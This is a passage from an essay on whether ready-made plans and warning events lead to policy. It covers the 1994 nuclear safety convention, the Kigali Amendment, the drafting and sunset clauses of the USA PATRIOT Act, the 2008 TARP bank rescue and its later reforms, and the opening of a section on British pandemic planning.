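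The content of the 1994 convention also suggests that sovereignty was the obstacle. Some states wanted it to cover the whole nuclear fuel cycle, including waste, but after long argument the negotiators limited it to civil power plants on land. The preamble reaffirms that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety. The convention imposes no penalties. Every three years each government reports on its own plants and the other parties review the report, an arrangement the drafters called an "incentive convention".

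This has worked better than critics expected. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, and many were publishing their reports. The parties that met that year also concluded that all of them were complying, although governments tend to be lenient when they review one another.

A later attempt to strengthen the convention is a clearer test. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required existing plants, as well as new ones, to meet stricter goals for preventing long-term contamination. In February 2015, the parties failed to agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. They had a recent disaster, a forum and a drafted amendment, but some of them would have had to make expensive changes to old reactors.

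### The Kigali Amendment

Governments can also adopt a finished proposal years after it was written, without a disaster to prompt them. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 commits countries to reducing their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners. It amends the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. Manufacturers had switched to HFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

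Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon offered another. For years India, China and several other developing countries delayed an agreement. They worried about the cost of substitutes, and some argued that HFCs belonged in the separate climate negotiations. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on the issue. Under the final agreement, richer countries began their cuts in 2019, most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze their use, and a group that includes India has until 2028. The protocol already had a fund to help poorer countries pay.

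Wilkinson and colleagues write that lasting international regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone. The Kigali Amendment is a partial counterexample. Nothing sudden happened between 2009 and 2016, and governments settled their differences by bargaining over money and dates. But they were amending an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which was adopted after the alarming discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole.

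### When warning events lead to agreements

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the UN Environment Programme had an established forum for negotiations, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to profit from substitutes. The hole increased the urgency, but states had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before the discovery was published.

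The Three Mile Island accident led to no treaty. About 140,000 people left the area, but very little radiation escaped and none of it harmed another country. The United States could fix the failures through its own regulator. The accident later had an effect abroad through the IAEA guidelines and an inspection body that American plant operators set up in 1979. That body became the model for a worldwide association of operators after Chernobyl.

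These cases suggest that an agreement is more likely when harm crosses borders, its cause is clear, a workable solution exists, and governments have a forum they trust and roughly similar interests. Chernobyl met all of these conditions for a treaty on warnings. Fallout reached much of Europe, and nobody could seriously dispute which reactor it had come from. The origin of COVID-19 was much harder to establish, and the United States and China quarrelled over it. The cause of an AI incident could also be hard to establish, because the fault might lie with the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker.

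The evidence for this list is thin. It comes from a handful of famous events, and the conditions overlap too much for anyone to measure their separate effects. Clear attribution can't be strictly necessary, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still establishing that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Cross-border harm matters partly because it changes whose interests are at stake. A country that receives fallout wants other countries to have a duty to warn it, even if it would rather not have that duty itself. The availability of a solution depends on what governments will pay for. The Swiss amendment failed even though it was a usable solution to a recognised problem.

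## The USA PATRIOT Act after 11 September 2001

The treaty on reactor safety took eight years, largely because governments were reluctant to bind themselves. A government that wants more power after a disaster can move much faster. Al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days later. The act widened the government's powers to wiretap, search, demand records and detain foreigners, and tightened the rules on money laundering.

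Attorney General John Ashcroft gave congressional leaders the Justice Department's draft on 19 September and wanted them to pass it by the end of that week. The Los Angeles Times' *Chief Architect of Patriot Act to Quit* (2003) credits the law mostly to Viet Dinh, one of Ashcroft's senior officials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, posted the department's long analysis of the bill. EFF (2001) argued that anything so detailed must have been a "wish list" that the department had kept for some time. The level of detail is weak evidence, because the department had enough lawyers to write a long document in a week. Stronger evidence is that members of Congress recognised some of the proposals as ones they had already rejected.

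### Five weeks for negotiators, hours for everyone else

Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, led the Senate's negotiations and gave an angry account of them in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). He said Ashcroft testified to the committee for an hour and three quarters, left before every member had asked a question, and had not answered their written questions by the final vote. On 30 September Leahy thought he had a deal under which judges would supervise the sharing of secret evidence, but the administration withdrew from it within two days. The bill skipped the usual committee stage, and the Senate passed it by 96 votes to 1 just before midnight on 11 October, according to PBS NewsHour's *Senate Approves Aviation Security, Anti-Terrorism Bills* (2001).

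The House Judiciary Committee had worked more carefully and approved its own bill by 36 to 0. On the morning of 12 October, House leaders replaced it with a text based mainly on the Senate's. Members got one hour of debate and no chance to amend it. In the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), one member complains that the bill is 140 pages long and another that it is 187. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001), written by its majority staff, most core provisions were very similar or identical to the committee's. But several changes weakened safeguards. For example, the new text let prosecutors share grand jury evidence without a court order, and gave Congress five years instead of two before it had to review the new powers.

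The two chambers then skipped the formal conference that normally reconciles their bills, and a few negotiators settled the differences privately. The House passed the resulting bill by 357 to 66 on 24 October, the day after it was introduced (Voteview House record, 2001). The Senate passed it by 98 to 1 on 25 October, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin casting the only vote against (Voteview Senate record, 2001).

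Rudolph Giuliani, New York's mayor at the time of the attacks, later claimed that the Act had received six weeks of intense scrutiny. A law professor replied in *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005) that most members of Congress had no idea of the details. Both were partly right, because negotiators and their staff worked on the text almost continuously for five weeks, but most members had only hours, or at most a day or two, with each version. They had seen many of the main ideas before but had no time to check how the final wording changed them.

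### Where three of the provisions came from

In the 1970s a Senate inquiry found that the FBI had used wiretaps to try to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and that intelligence agencies had kept files on lawful protesters. Congress and successive attorneys general then limited what criminal investigators and intelligence agencies could collect and share with each other. In 2000 Senators Jon Kyl and Dianne Feinstein proposed letting investigators give intelligence agencies what they learned from criminal wiretaps. The Justice Department opposed this, arguing that it could already share the most important information about terrorism, and that a broader rule could complicate prosecutions and expose information about Americans. The Senate passed a softened version, and the House never took it up. A year later, under a new president, the department asked for a much broader power than the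 one it had opposed. The final Act let investigators share wiretap evidence without telling a judge, and required them only to notify the court after sharing grand jury evidence.

The second provision concerned pen registers, which record the numbers that a telephone dials but are not supposed to capture the conversation. The old law described them as devices attached to telephone lines, so it was hard to apply to the internet. Investigators also needed a new order for each district that a call passed through. Leahy proposed updating the law in 1998, in a bill with then-Senator Ashcroft, and again in 1999 and 2000. The main dispute was apparently over how much power judges should get to review requests in return for the update. Judges had to approve any request in which a prosecutor certified that the information was relevant, and Leahy wanted them to be able to examine the facts behind the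 certification. The Clinton administration and the House Judiciary Committee both supported such a check in 2000. After the attacks, the Justice Department got orders that were valid nationwide and covered the internet, but judges still could not question the certification.

The Act's definition of domestic terrorism closely resembles one that Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed in May 1995, a month after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. His amendment also included broader powers for emergency wiretaps. Republicans, including Ashcroft, defeated it in a largely party-line vote, and one of them objected to any further expansion of the wiretap laws. The amendment failed even though the text was ready and a terrible attack had just occurred. The 2001 attack was far larger, and the administration that wanted the powers belonged to the party that had resisted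 them in 1995.

Two of the Act's best-known powers extended existing law. A roving wiretap follows a person from phone to phone, so investigators don't need a new order whenever a suspect switches. Criminal investigators had been able to get roving wiretaps since 1986, and the Act made them available under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 law under which a secret court approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. Swire's *The System of Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Law* explains that Congress passed FISA because presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had claimed an "inherent authority" to order national security wiretaps themselves. The business-records power, section 215 of the Act, expanded a 1998 provision from the records of a few kinds of company, such as hotels and car rental firms, to any records or other objects.

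### Whether the draft chose the policy

Critics of the Act often argue that the government passed these powers because it had them ready, whether or not terrorism required them. Leahy's annotated list compares 24 surveillance sections with the department's draft and labels 5 as the same, 11 as narrowed or otherwise changed, and 8 as new. But Leahy had an interest in making his own improvements look large. ACRL's *Washington Hotline*, a news column for librarians, judged that Congress had "only modestly changed" Ashcroft's proposal.

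The librarians seem closer to the truth about the powers themselves, because the bargaining began from the department's draft. For example, FISA wiretaps had been available only when foreign intelligence was "the purpose" of an investigation. The department wanted to change this to "a purpose", and Congress settled on "a significant purpose", which was much closer to the department's request than to the old wording.

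Congress refused some of the department's requests, even in those weeks. It rejected proposals to allow evidence from foreign wiretaps that would have been illegal in the United States, and to freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before conviction. Feingold said the department had wanted the second power for years. Congress also had other texts to draw on. Leahy had brought his own proposals to the meeting on 19 September, and the final Act included parts of his earlier bill on help for crime victims and an older proposal by Senator Joseph Biden on biological weapons. The money-laundering rules came from Congress.

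Congress would probably have passed a surveillance law that autumn even without Ashcroft's draft, but that law might well have kept the court supervision that Leahy negotiated and then lost. The draft's influence is clearest in powers that had little to do with the attacks. The Act let investigators of any federal crime search a home secretly and tell the owner later, which some courts had already allowed within limits. In fiscal year 2013, fewer than 1% of requests for secret-search warrants involved terrorism, and most involved drugs. Secret searches may be a reasonable way to investigate drug dealers, but Congress never considered that question separately.

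### The sunset clauses

Neither the Justice Department's draft nor the Senate's first bill contained a sunset clause. The House committee wanted the main surveillance powers to expire after two years, and the full House chose five. The administration tried to remove the clause during the last negotiations, but the final Act kept it and set the powers to expire after four years, at the end of 2005. The clause did not cover secret searches or the wider use of pen registers in criminal cases.

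In the 9/11 Memorial's *Debate in the House of Representatives on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2001), Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the sunset the major safeguard in the committee's bill, because officials who must soon ask for a power again have a reason not to abuse it. Bob Barr, a Republican with doubts about the bill, supported it partly because the sunset would let Congress evaluate the powers later. A sunset can therefore help a broad power to pass, which is a drawback if legislators later evaluate that power poorly.

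The money-laundering title reversed the default: it would end after September 2004 only if Congress passed a resolution to end it. Congress never did.

When the surveillance powers first came up for renewal in late 2005, senators from both parties blocked a bill that they thought had too few safeguards. Leahy (2005) supported a six-month extension to leave time for improvements, and the House cut the extension to five weeks. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring sections permanent and renewed the other two, which covered roving wiretaps and business records, until the end of 2009. It also let companies go to court to challenge orders for their records, and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI used some of its powers.

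The audits may have been the most useful result. In 2007 the inspector general reported that the FBI had repeatedly broken the rules on national security letters, which it uses to demand phone and financial records without a judge's approval. The PATRIOT Act had made these letters much easier to issue, and that change had no expiration date. Congress learned of the problem partly because other powers in the act had been about to expire.

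The next round of renewals went worse. Between 2009 and 2011, Congress repeatedly extended the two remaining powers and a related one from 2004, with almost no changes. By then the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, under a program that most Americans had never heard of.

### Bulk telephone records

On 4 October 2001, while Congress was still debating the bill, Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect communications without court orders. Washingtonian's *A View From Inside the NSA's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2012) reports that the agency called its top technologist, Mike Wertheimer, into the office two days later, a Saturday, and brought him into the programme. Part of the programme was the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which showed who called whom, when and for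 how long.

In May 2006, two months after the first renewal, the FISA court agreed to put this collection under section 215. The law now allowed orders for records relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant, because analysts searching for a suspect's unknown associates could not tell beforehand whose calls would matter. The court accepted this, and large phone companies had to hand over their customers' call records every day.

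In 2001 Senator Russ Feingold warned that section 215 would let the government go on a "fishing expedition" and collect information on virtually anyone. The Justice Department's original draft would have let the government demand records without a court order, but Congress insisted on requiring one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court later approved the bulk collection of phone records after hearing only the government's side in secret.

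Members could ask to read classified papers about the programme before they voted in 2010 and 2011, but many never saw them. Those who did could not explain the problem in public. Senator Ron Wyden could only warn that the government had a secret interpretation of the law that would shock people. The public learned what he meant in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

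In November 2014 a bill to end bulk collection got 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The business-records power was due to expire on 1 June 2015. In May a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never permitted bulk collection. The Senate missed the deadline and the power briefly lapsed, but on 2 June the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32. Under the new law, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected with a specific person, account or device. By then the leak was two years old and the Senate was under more conservative control, so the deadline, together with the court ruling, was probably a large part of why the bill passed. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree on another renewal, and the powers expired except for older investigations.

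The sunsets gave reformers leverage once they knew what to ask for, but they did little to reveal how officials were using the powers, which emerged through audits and a leak. A sunset also covers only the powers that a legislature has granted. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich later disclosed, in a letter quoted in emptywheel's *Six Data Points about the CIA Dragnet*, that the CIA had run its own bulk programme outside the laws Congress had been reforming.

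### What the powers contributed

Defenders of the Act usually start with the FBI's failures before the attacks. In August 2001 its counterterrorism squad in New York learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, had recently entered the country. The Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts* recounts that the squad was getting ready to look for him when it was told that it shouldn't have the information and couldn't act on it, because of "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. Al-Mihdhar was on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

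The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, found in its 2004 report that everyone involved in this episode had been confused about the rules, and that the agents could have searched for Mihdhar under an existing criminal case. That weakens the claim that the old law was to blame, but the new one could still be useful, since agents who are afraid of breaking a rule may need a law that plainly permits what they want to do. The Commission concluded that the Act's provisions on sharing information appeared to be beneficial on balance.

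Official reviews found much less benefit from section 215. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not find one threat to the United States in which the bulk phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who sent money to a Somali armed group and was not planning an attack. The FBI might have found him anyway. The inspector general separately reviewed the FBI's ordinary use of section 215 from 2007 to 2009. Agents told his staff that records obtained this way had helped them develop leads and corroborate other information, but they could not name any major case development that had resulted from them.

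After more than a decade, the government could point to few results from its most intrusive use of the Act, the bulk collection of call records. Small contributions can still add up, and an investigation that rules people out may be valuable without producing a visible success. But the case for letting investigators share information was much stronger than the case for letting them collect call records in bulk, and Congress had voted on both in a single bill.

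### Hart-Rudman and the Department of Homeland Security

Another plan suited the attacks better but took far longer to become law. A federal commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had warned in 1999 that Americans were likely to die in attacks on their own soil, possibly in large numbers. In early 2001 it proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Federal Emergency Management Agency with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. Representative Mac Thornberry turned the proposal into a bill in March, but it had made no progress by September.

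In October 2001, Bush responded to the attacks by setting up a small White House office rather than a department. Its head, Tom Ridge, could coordinate agencies but had little power to command them. For eight months the administration argued that a department was unnecessary, while Lieberman and others pushed for one in Congress. In June 2002 Bush reversed himself and presented a plan, drafted in secret by a few aides, for a much larger department than the commission had proposed. Congress passed it that November after a long dispute over the staff's employment rights. The new department took over all or part of 22 agencies, with about 170,000 employees.

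The commission's plan followed the usual advice on preparation, since it was public, bipartisan and written before the attacks. But it threatened the agencies that would lose staff and the congressional committees that oversaw them, and the president could instead set up an office on his own authority. Ashcroft's draft had the support of the administration that would use the powers, and few organised interests stood to lose from it. This difference in support and opposition probably mattered more than how ready either text was.

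The commission's plan also addressed only part of the failure. It covered borders and disaster response, while the 9/11 Commission later found some of the most serious mistakes in how the CIA and the FBI handled the information they had. Neither agency joined the new department. Congress did not reorganise the intelligence agencies until December 2004, after the 9/11 Commission had spent more than a year and a half working out what had gone wrong.

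## The US bank rescue of 2008

The homeland security plan was not adopted until there was a president who wanted it. In 2008, the officials who had written the bank rescue plan also expected to carry it out, and Congress gave them $700 billion within two weeks of their request. Days later, they dropped the option they had requested the money for and chose another from the plan's list of options.

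American lenders had spent years making home loans to people who could not repay them, and Wall Street had bundled the loans into securities that banks bought. When house prices fell, nobody could say what these securities were worth or which banks held the worst ones. Treasury officials compared the problem to mad cow disease because investors could not tell which securities were toxic and so avoided them all. Phillip Swagel, who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, reports the comparison in *The Financial Crisis* (2009), an insider's account that he concedes readers will probably find defensive.

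### The "Break the Glass" memo

Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, had told his staff in 2006 to prepare for a financial shock. The work became urgent in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, financed its sale to a rival. Swagel and Neel Kashkari, one of Paulson's advisers, wrote a memo on what to do if the crisis got worse. They went through more than a dozen versions, and in April they and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman. They called it "Break the Glass", after the pane over a fire alarm. Kashkari later described it as ten pages with "No details, just concepts" (McCormick 2023, *Break the Glass*).

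The memo had four main options. Under one, the government would buy mortgage assets that banks could not sell. Private managers would look after the assets, and taxpayers would take any loss or gain. With the bad assets off their books, banks might start lending again.

The government could insure the assets instead of buying them. Insurance costs the government little at first, but Swagel points out that charging too little for it is much the same as overpaying for the assets, and the public is less likely to notice.

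A third option was to buy shares in the banks, which would directly strengthen them against losses. Paulson opposed almost anything that people could call nationalisation. Three other members of his team wrote in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) that he thought government ownership would invite political interference and make it hard for banks to return to profit and private ownership.

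Finally, the government could refinance risky mortgages into loans it guaranteed, so that more borrowers kept paying and the securities recovered some value. That would help homeowners as well as banks, but it would also help some people who had borrowed recklessly.

Swagel and Kashkari had a $500 billion fund in mind. Outside economists had estimated that American financial firms would lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities, and the two men thought a mix of asset purchases, share purchases and private money would roughly offset those losses.

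All of this needed new legislation, and the Treasury did not ask for it. The economy was still growing that spring, and tax rebates meant to stimulate it were only starting to go out. Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would give the Treasury Secretary such a fund, let alone allow him to keep it in reserve. Jester and colleagues add that a refusal by Congress might have set off the collapse the officials wanted to prevent. So the officials waited until Paulson and Bernanke could truthfully tell Congress that the system was about to fail, though they knew this might be too late.

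They were probably right about Congress. But the Treasury did not need anyone's permission to work out how to run an auction of mortgage securities, or what terms to offer a bank for its shares.

### Lehman Brothers

When an ordinary American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take it over, sell it or wind it down, and keep insured deposits available. In 2008 no agency had this power over an investment bank. When Lehman Brothers was about to fail that September, officials could look for a buyer, lend to it through the Federal Reserve, or leave it to the bankruptcy courts. They found no buyer, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

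At first the Treasury thought the day had gone well. But the Reserve Fund, a money market fund that investors had considered about as safe as a bank account, had lent to Lehman, and the fund's shares fell below their fixed value of one dollar. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from such funds that month. The funds were major buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to cover everyday costs, and some companies told the Treasury they were worried about paying their staff. On 16 September the Fed lent to AIG, a huge insurer, to keep it from failing too.

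Paulson and Bernanke maintained that they had no legal power to save an insolvent firm. Swagel mostly agrees, but he concedes that the Fed could in principle have lent against the assets Lehman had not yet pledged, which might have allowed time for a more orderly end. In a comment published with Swagel's paper, the economist Luigi Zingales instead blames a lack of political will. He points out that officials had helped Bear Stearns even though the Fed's authority to do so was also doubtful.

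Zingales is probably right that officials had more freedom to act than they admitted, but a loan could only have delayed the problem, because no agency had the power to take control of Lehman, keep its essential business running and make its creditors bear losses in an orderly way. The collapse of Bear Stearns six months earlier had made the need for such a procedure obvious, but the United States still did not have one.

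### Three pages for $700 billion

By 17 September Paulson had decided on a large intervention, and he wanted Congress to endorse it explicitly. He refused to look for a loophole, such as drawing on $300 billion that Congress had authorised in July for refinancing mortgages. Treasury and Fed staff went through the options by telephone late into that night, and Swagel recalls that the options were familiar from the spring. The next evening Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders how serious the danger was, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill.

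Under the bill, Paulson could spend $700 billion on mortgage-related assets over two years, on whatever terms he chose, and no court could review his decisions. The ban on court review caused an uproar. Swagel says the Treasury meant the bill as a starting point, and he admits that sending something so sparse was a mistake.

A more important but less noticed change widened the range of assets the Treasury could buy. The first draft covered only mortgages and instruments based on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*. A draft of 21 September added any other financial instrument that the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged it necessary to buy for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had doubts about relying on asset purchases alone and wanted the authority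 to be broad.

On 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205, and the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 8.8 percent that day. The Senate then passed an amended version, which the House approved on 3 October by 263 to 171. The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), kept the broad clause, released the money in stages and put some limits on executives' pay. Congress's audit office, a new inspector general and a special congressional panel would watch how the Treasury spent the money.

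Most of the law's safeguards were already in the version that the House rejected, so the negotiations before the vote improved the law more than the defeat did. Zingales, by contrast, praises the rejection as a refusal to sign a blank cheque, and complains that members changed their minds after the Senate added unrelated favours.

### From mortgage assets to bank shares

Share prices kept falling after the law passed, and buying assets looked far too slow. The Treasury would have had to price more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, each with its own pool of loans. It could not expect to hold even a test auction, for perhaps a few hundred million dollars, before December. Swagel estimates that spending the money this way might have taken two years or more. Buying shares was simpler, because the Treasury could offer every bank the same terms, and it also did more per dollar.

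Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans and securities, financed with $90 million of deposits and other debts. The remaining $10 million is its capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. If regulators require capital of at least 10 percent of assets, the bank is at the limit and cannot expand. The government then spends $5 million on it.

| | Assets | Debts | Capital | New loans the bank can make |
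|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100m | $90m | $10m | none |
| Government buys $5m of its securities | $100m | $90m | $10m | $5m |
| Government buys $5m of new shares | $105m | $90m | $15m | $50m |

If the government buys securities at the value in the bank's books, the bank exchanges $5 million of securities for $5 million of cash, which it can lend. If the government buys new shares, the bank gets the same cash, but its capital also rises to $15 million, enough to support $150 million of assets. It can lend the $5 million, borrow another $45 million and lend that as well. Jester and colleagues put the real figure at $8 to $12 of lending capacity for each dollar invested.

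Buying a bank's assets adds to its capital only by the amount the government pays above their book value. Swagel argued at the time that the Treasury would not have to overpay deliberately, because announcing a big buyer would itself raise prices. This is a fair point, but it makes the benefit depend on how markets react. The arithmetic also somewhat overstates the benefit of buying shares. *Lowering the Cost of Bank Recapitalization* (2009) points out that when a bank is close to insolvency, new money helps its creditors before it adds to capital. A frightened bank may also hold on to the money instead of lending it.

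The Treasury had been working on a plan to match whatever private investors put into a bank, but by October there were hardly any private investors to match. Officials wrote new terms in four days. On 13 October Paulson called the heads of nine major banks to the Treasury and offered them $125 billion between them, and all nine accepted. The government received shares without normal voting rights that paid 5 percent a year, rising to 9 percent after five years to encourage the banks to buy them back. No law allowed the Treasury to force money on a healthy bank, which is why the terms were generous. (The economist Alan Blinder observed that some of the banks had made it very clear they did not want the money, so there was evidently pressure too.)

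The FDIC agreed at the same time to guarantee new bank debt. Banks had been charging each other almost 3.5 percentage points more than a nearly riskless rate for one-month loans, and this gap then fell to about 1 point. Zingales thinks it is unclear whether the share purchases or the guarantee helped more. Citigroup needed another $20 billion in November.

### What the memo supplied

The memo was five months old when Lehman failed. It listed both the original plan and its replacement, which helped the Treasury and the Fed settle on a proposal within days. But people in the markets had been urging the Treasury to buy bad assets before Swagel and Kashkari wrote the memo, and academic economists were publicly calling for share purchases in September. Shortly after the law passed, Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008) discussed how to buy both assets and shares under it. Without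 the memo, officials would probably have arrived at the same options a few days later. That delay would have mattered a great deal that month, but the memo's contribution was modest.

Two of the most important measures were outside the four main options. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and in October the FDIC guaranteed bank debt. Both agencies relied on powers they already had. The Treasury used an existing emergency fund, and the FDIC used an exception in its governing law for threats to the whole financial system.

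Zingales compares the memo to a hurricane plan that takes two months to start working, and asks why nobody filled in the details between March and September. The criticism is mostly fair, since officials could have drafted terms for buying shares as easily in May as in October. But the matching plan shows that a more detailed plan can be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

The law's breadth mattered more than the memo. If Congress had passed the first draft, the Treasury would have had $700 billion for auctions that could not start until December. Swagel claims that even this draft covered shares in companies that make mortgage loans, but this provision would have been a strained basis for investing $250 billion in banks.

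The law's breadth also had a drawback. By Swagel's account, Congress would never have approved a proposal to buy stakes in banks. House Republicans would have rejected it as nationalisation, and Democrats would not have voted for something so unpopular without Republican support. He insists that the Treasury did not plan a bait and switch. But Jester and colleagues report that, before the final vote, they and Bernanke told Paulson that share purchases would most likely be necessary, and that Paulson agreed and told President Bush. Members therefore voted on a programme for buying mortgage assets when the officials behind it already expected to need share purchases. The broad clause was in the text, but this is a weak form of consent. In December Bush used the same law to lend to car makers after a separate bill to help them had failed in the Senate.

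When nobody knows what will work in an emergency, it still seems right to give officials a wide choice of methods but limit the money and the time. TARP did this reasonably well. Congress could refuse to release the second half of the fund, and by November Treasury officials were worried that it would.

### Banks and homeowners

Millions of people were losing their homes while the banks received public money. Blinder noted that the law mentioned foreclosure prevention at least a dozen times, yet the Bush administration spent none of the fund on it.

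In October 2007, Treasury economists designed a plan to help struggling homeowners by subsidizing lenders that cut their interest rates. The lender would pay for the first half a percentage point of the cut, and the government would split the cost of up to four more points with the lender for five years. The economists calculated that the plan could keep several million people in their homes. It went unused until March 2009, when the Obama administration adopted a version of it.

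Swagel replies that the money was limited and bank losses were still growing, so Paulson wanted to save what remained to prevent a collapse. The law also authorised the Treasury to buy or guarantee troubled assets, not to pay subsidies. Members of Congress kept demanding help for homeowners but did not want to cast a recorded vote for it, because some of the money would go to people who had bought houses they could never afford. Subsidies to homeowners also would not have been repaid, whereas the government committed $250 billion to the bank programmes and had received $275 billion by 2018, according to Jester and colleagues.

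The first part of this reply is convincing for October 2008, when a collapse of the banks would have hurt homeowners as well. The political part is weaker, because the bank rescue was unpopular too. When the House rejected it, Paulson and Bernanke argued for it again, but they made no comparable effort for homeowners. The profit on the bank programmes also does not account for the risk that taxpayers carried, and Swagel accepts that the Treasury got worse terms than the investor Warren Buffett had got from Goldman Sachs a few weeks earlier. The subsidy plan was older than the memo and, judging by Kashkari's description, much more detailed, but no powerful official was willing to tell Congress that it could not wait.

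### The reforms of 2010

Congress did not pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of financial regulation, until July 2010, and hardly any Republicans voted for it. Politics often polarises after a financial crisis. One part of the act came from a proposal that predated the memo. In the summer of 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a commission to check the safety of financial products, much as an existing one did for household goods. She wrote in "Unsafe at Any Rate", an article in the journal *Democracy*, that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but a family could take out a mortgage with a similar chance of putting them on the street.

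The Obama administration included a version of this in its 2009 reform plan, and Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress could have given the Fed stronger powers over mortgages instead, since the Fed and several other agencies already shared the job of protecting borrowers. Warren therefore probably had a large influence on the choice of a separate agency. She had also gained a public platform as chair of the congressional panel that oversaw TARP. Opposition to the bureau has continued, and in 2025 Congress cut its maximum funding by almost half and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

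Congress had less to invent for resolution authority, the power to take over and wind down a failing firm, because the FDIC had long had it for ordinary banks. But Congress was slow to extend it. A year after Lehman's failure, Hoenig, Morris and Spong (2009) noted in *Resolution Process for Financial Companies that Pose Systemic Risk* that regulators still could not use it on bank holding companies or other financial firms. Dodd-Frank extended it to any financial firm whose failure would threaten the financial system, and required the largest ones to write plans for their own orderly failure. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve also tells large firms to list steps, such as selling parts of the business, that could restore confidence without extraordinary government support.

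The third reform was international. Most banks had met the official capital standards before the crisis, but by 2008 markets no longer believed that the standards meant much. In 2010 the Basel Committee, a forum of bank regulators, agreed on stricter ones, known as Basel III. Banks now need common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, of at least 7 percent of their risk-weighted assets, including a buffer for bad times. The old minimum was 2 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the crisis with producing both Basel III and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. In both cases governments strengthened something they already had, since the board replaced a similar forum from 1999. Some people think the new standards are still far too low. The *Summary for Policymakers* from the Minneapolis Fed, which Neel Kashkari heads, proposes 23.5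 percent for large banks.

In the spring of 2023 three sizeable banks failed: Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. Better Markets (2024), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic had filed their first resolution plans only a few months earlier and that the FDIC had not yet reviewed them. Signature's first plan was due in June, three months after it failed. To protect all the depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, regulators resorted to the emergency exception that the FDIC had used in October 2008.

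## Pandemic plans and COVID-19

The British and American governments had pandemic plans much longer than the Treasury's ten-page plan for a financial crisis, and had tested them in large exercises. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which ranks 195 countries by how ready they are for an epidemic, put the United States first, the United Kingdom second and South Korea ninth. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed roughly one in every 1,000 people in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and fewer than one in 50,000 in South Korea.

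Planning can't explain all of that gap. South Koreans were quicker to wear masks, for example, and their largest early outbreak centred on a church that had a list of its members. But of the three governments, only South Korea's had seriously prepared to stop a new virus from spreading.

### Britain's plan for influenza

The UK had one national strategy for a pandemic, which the Department of Health published in November 2011 after a mild outbreak of swine flu. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines it at length in *Module 1 report* (2024). The planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of the sick would die, which would have meant up to 837,500 deaths in 2020. They thought they almost certainly could not keep a new virus out or contain it, so they planned for the consequences. Healthy people would carry on as normally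 as they could, hospitals would cut back to emergency care, and local services would "cope with" as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. The government would rely on people to follow its advice and would use legal force only as a last resort.

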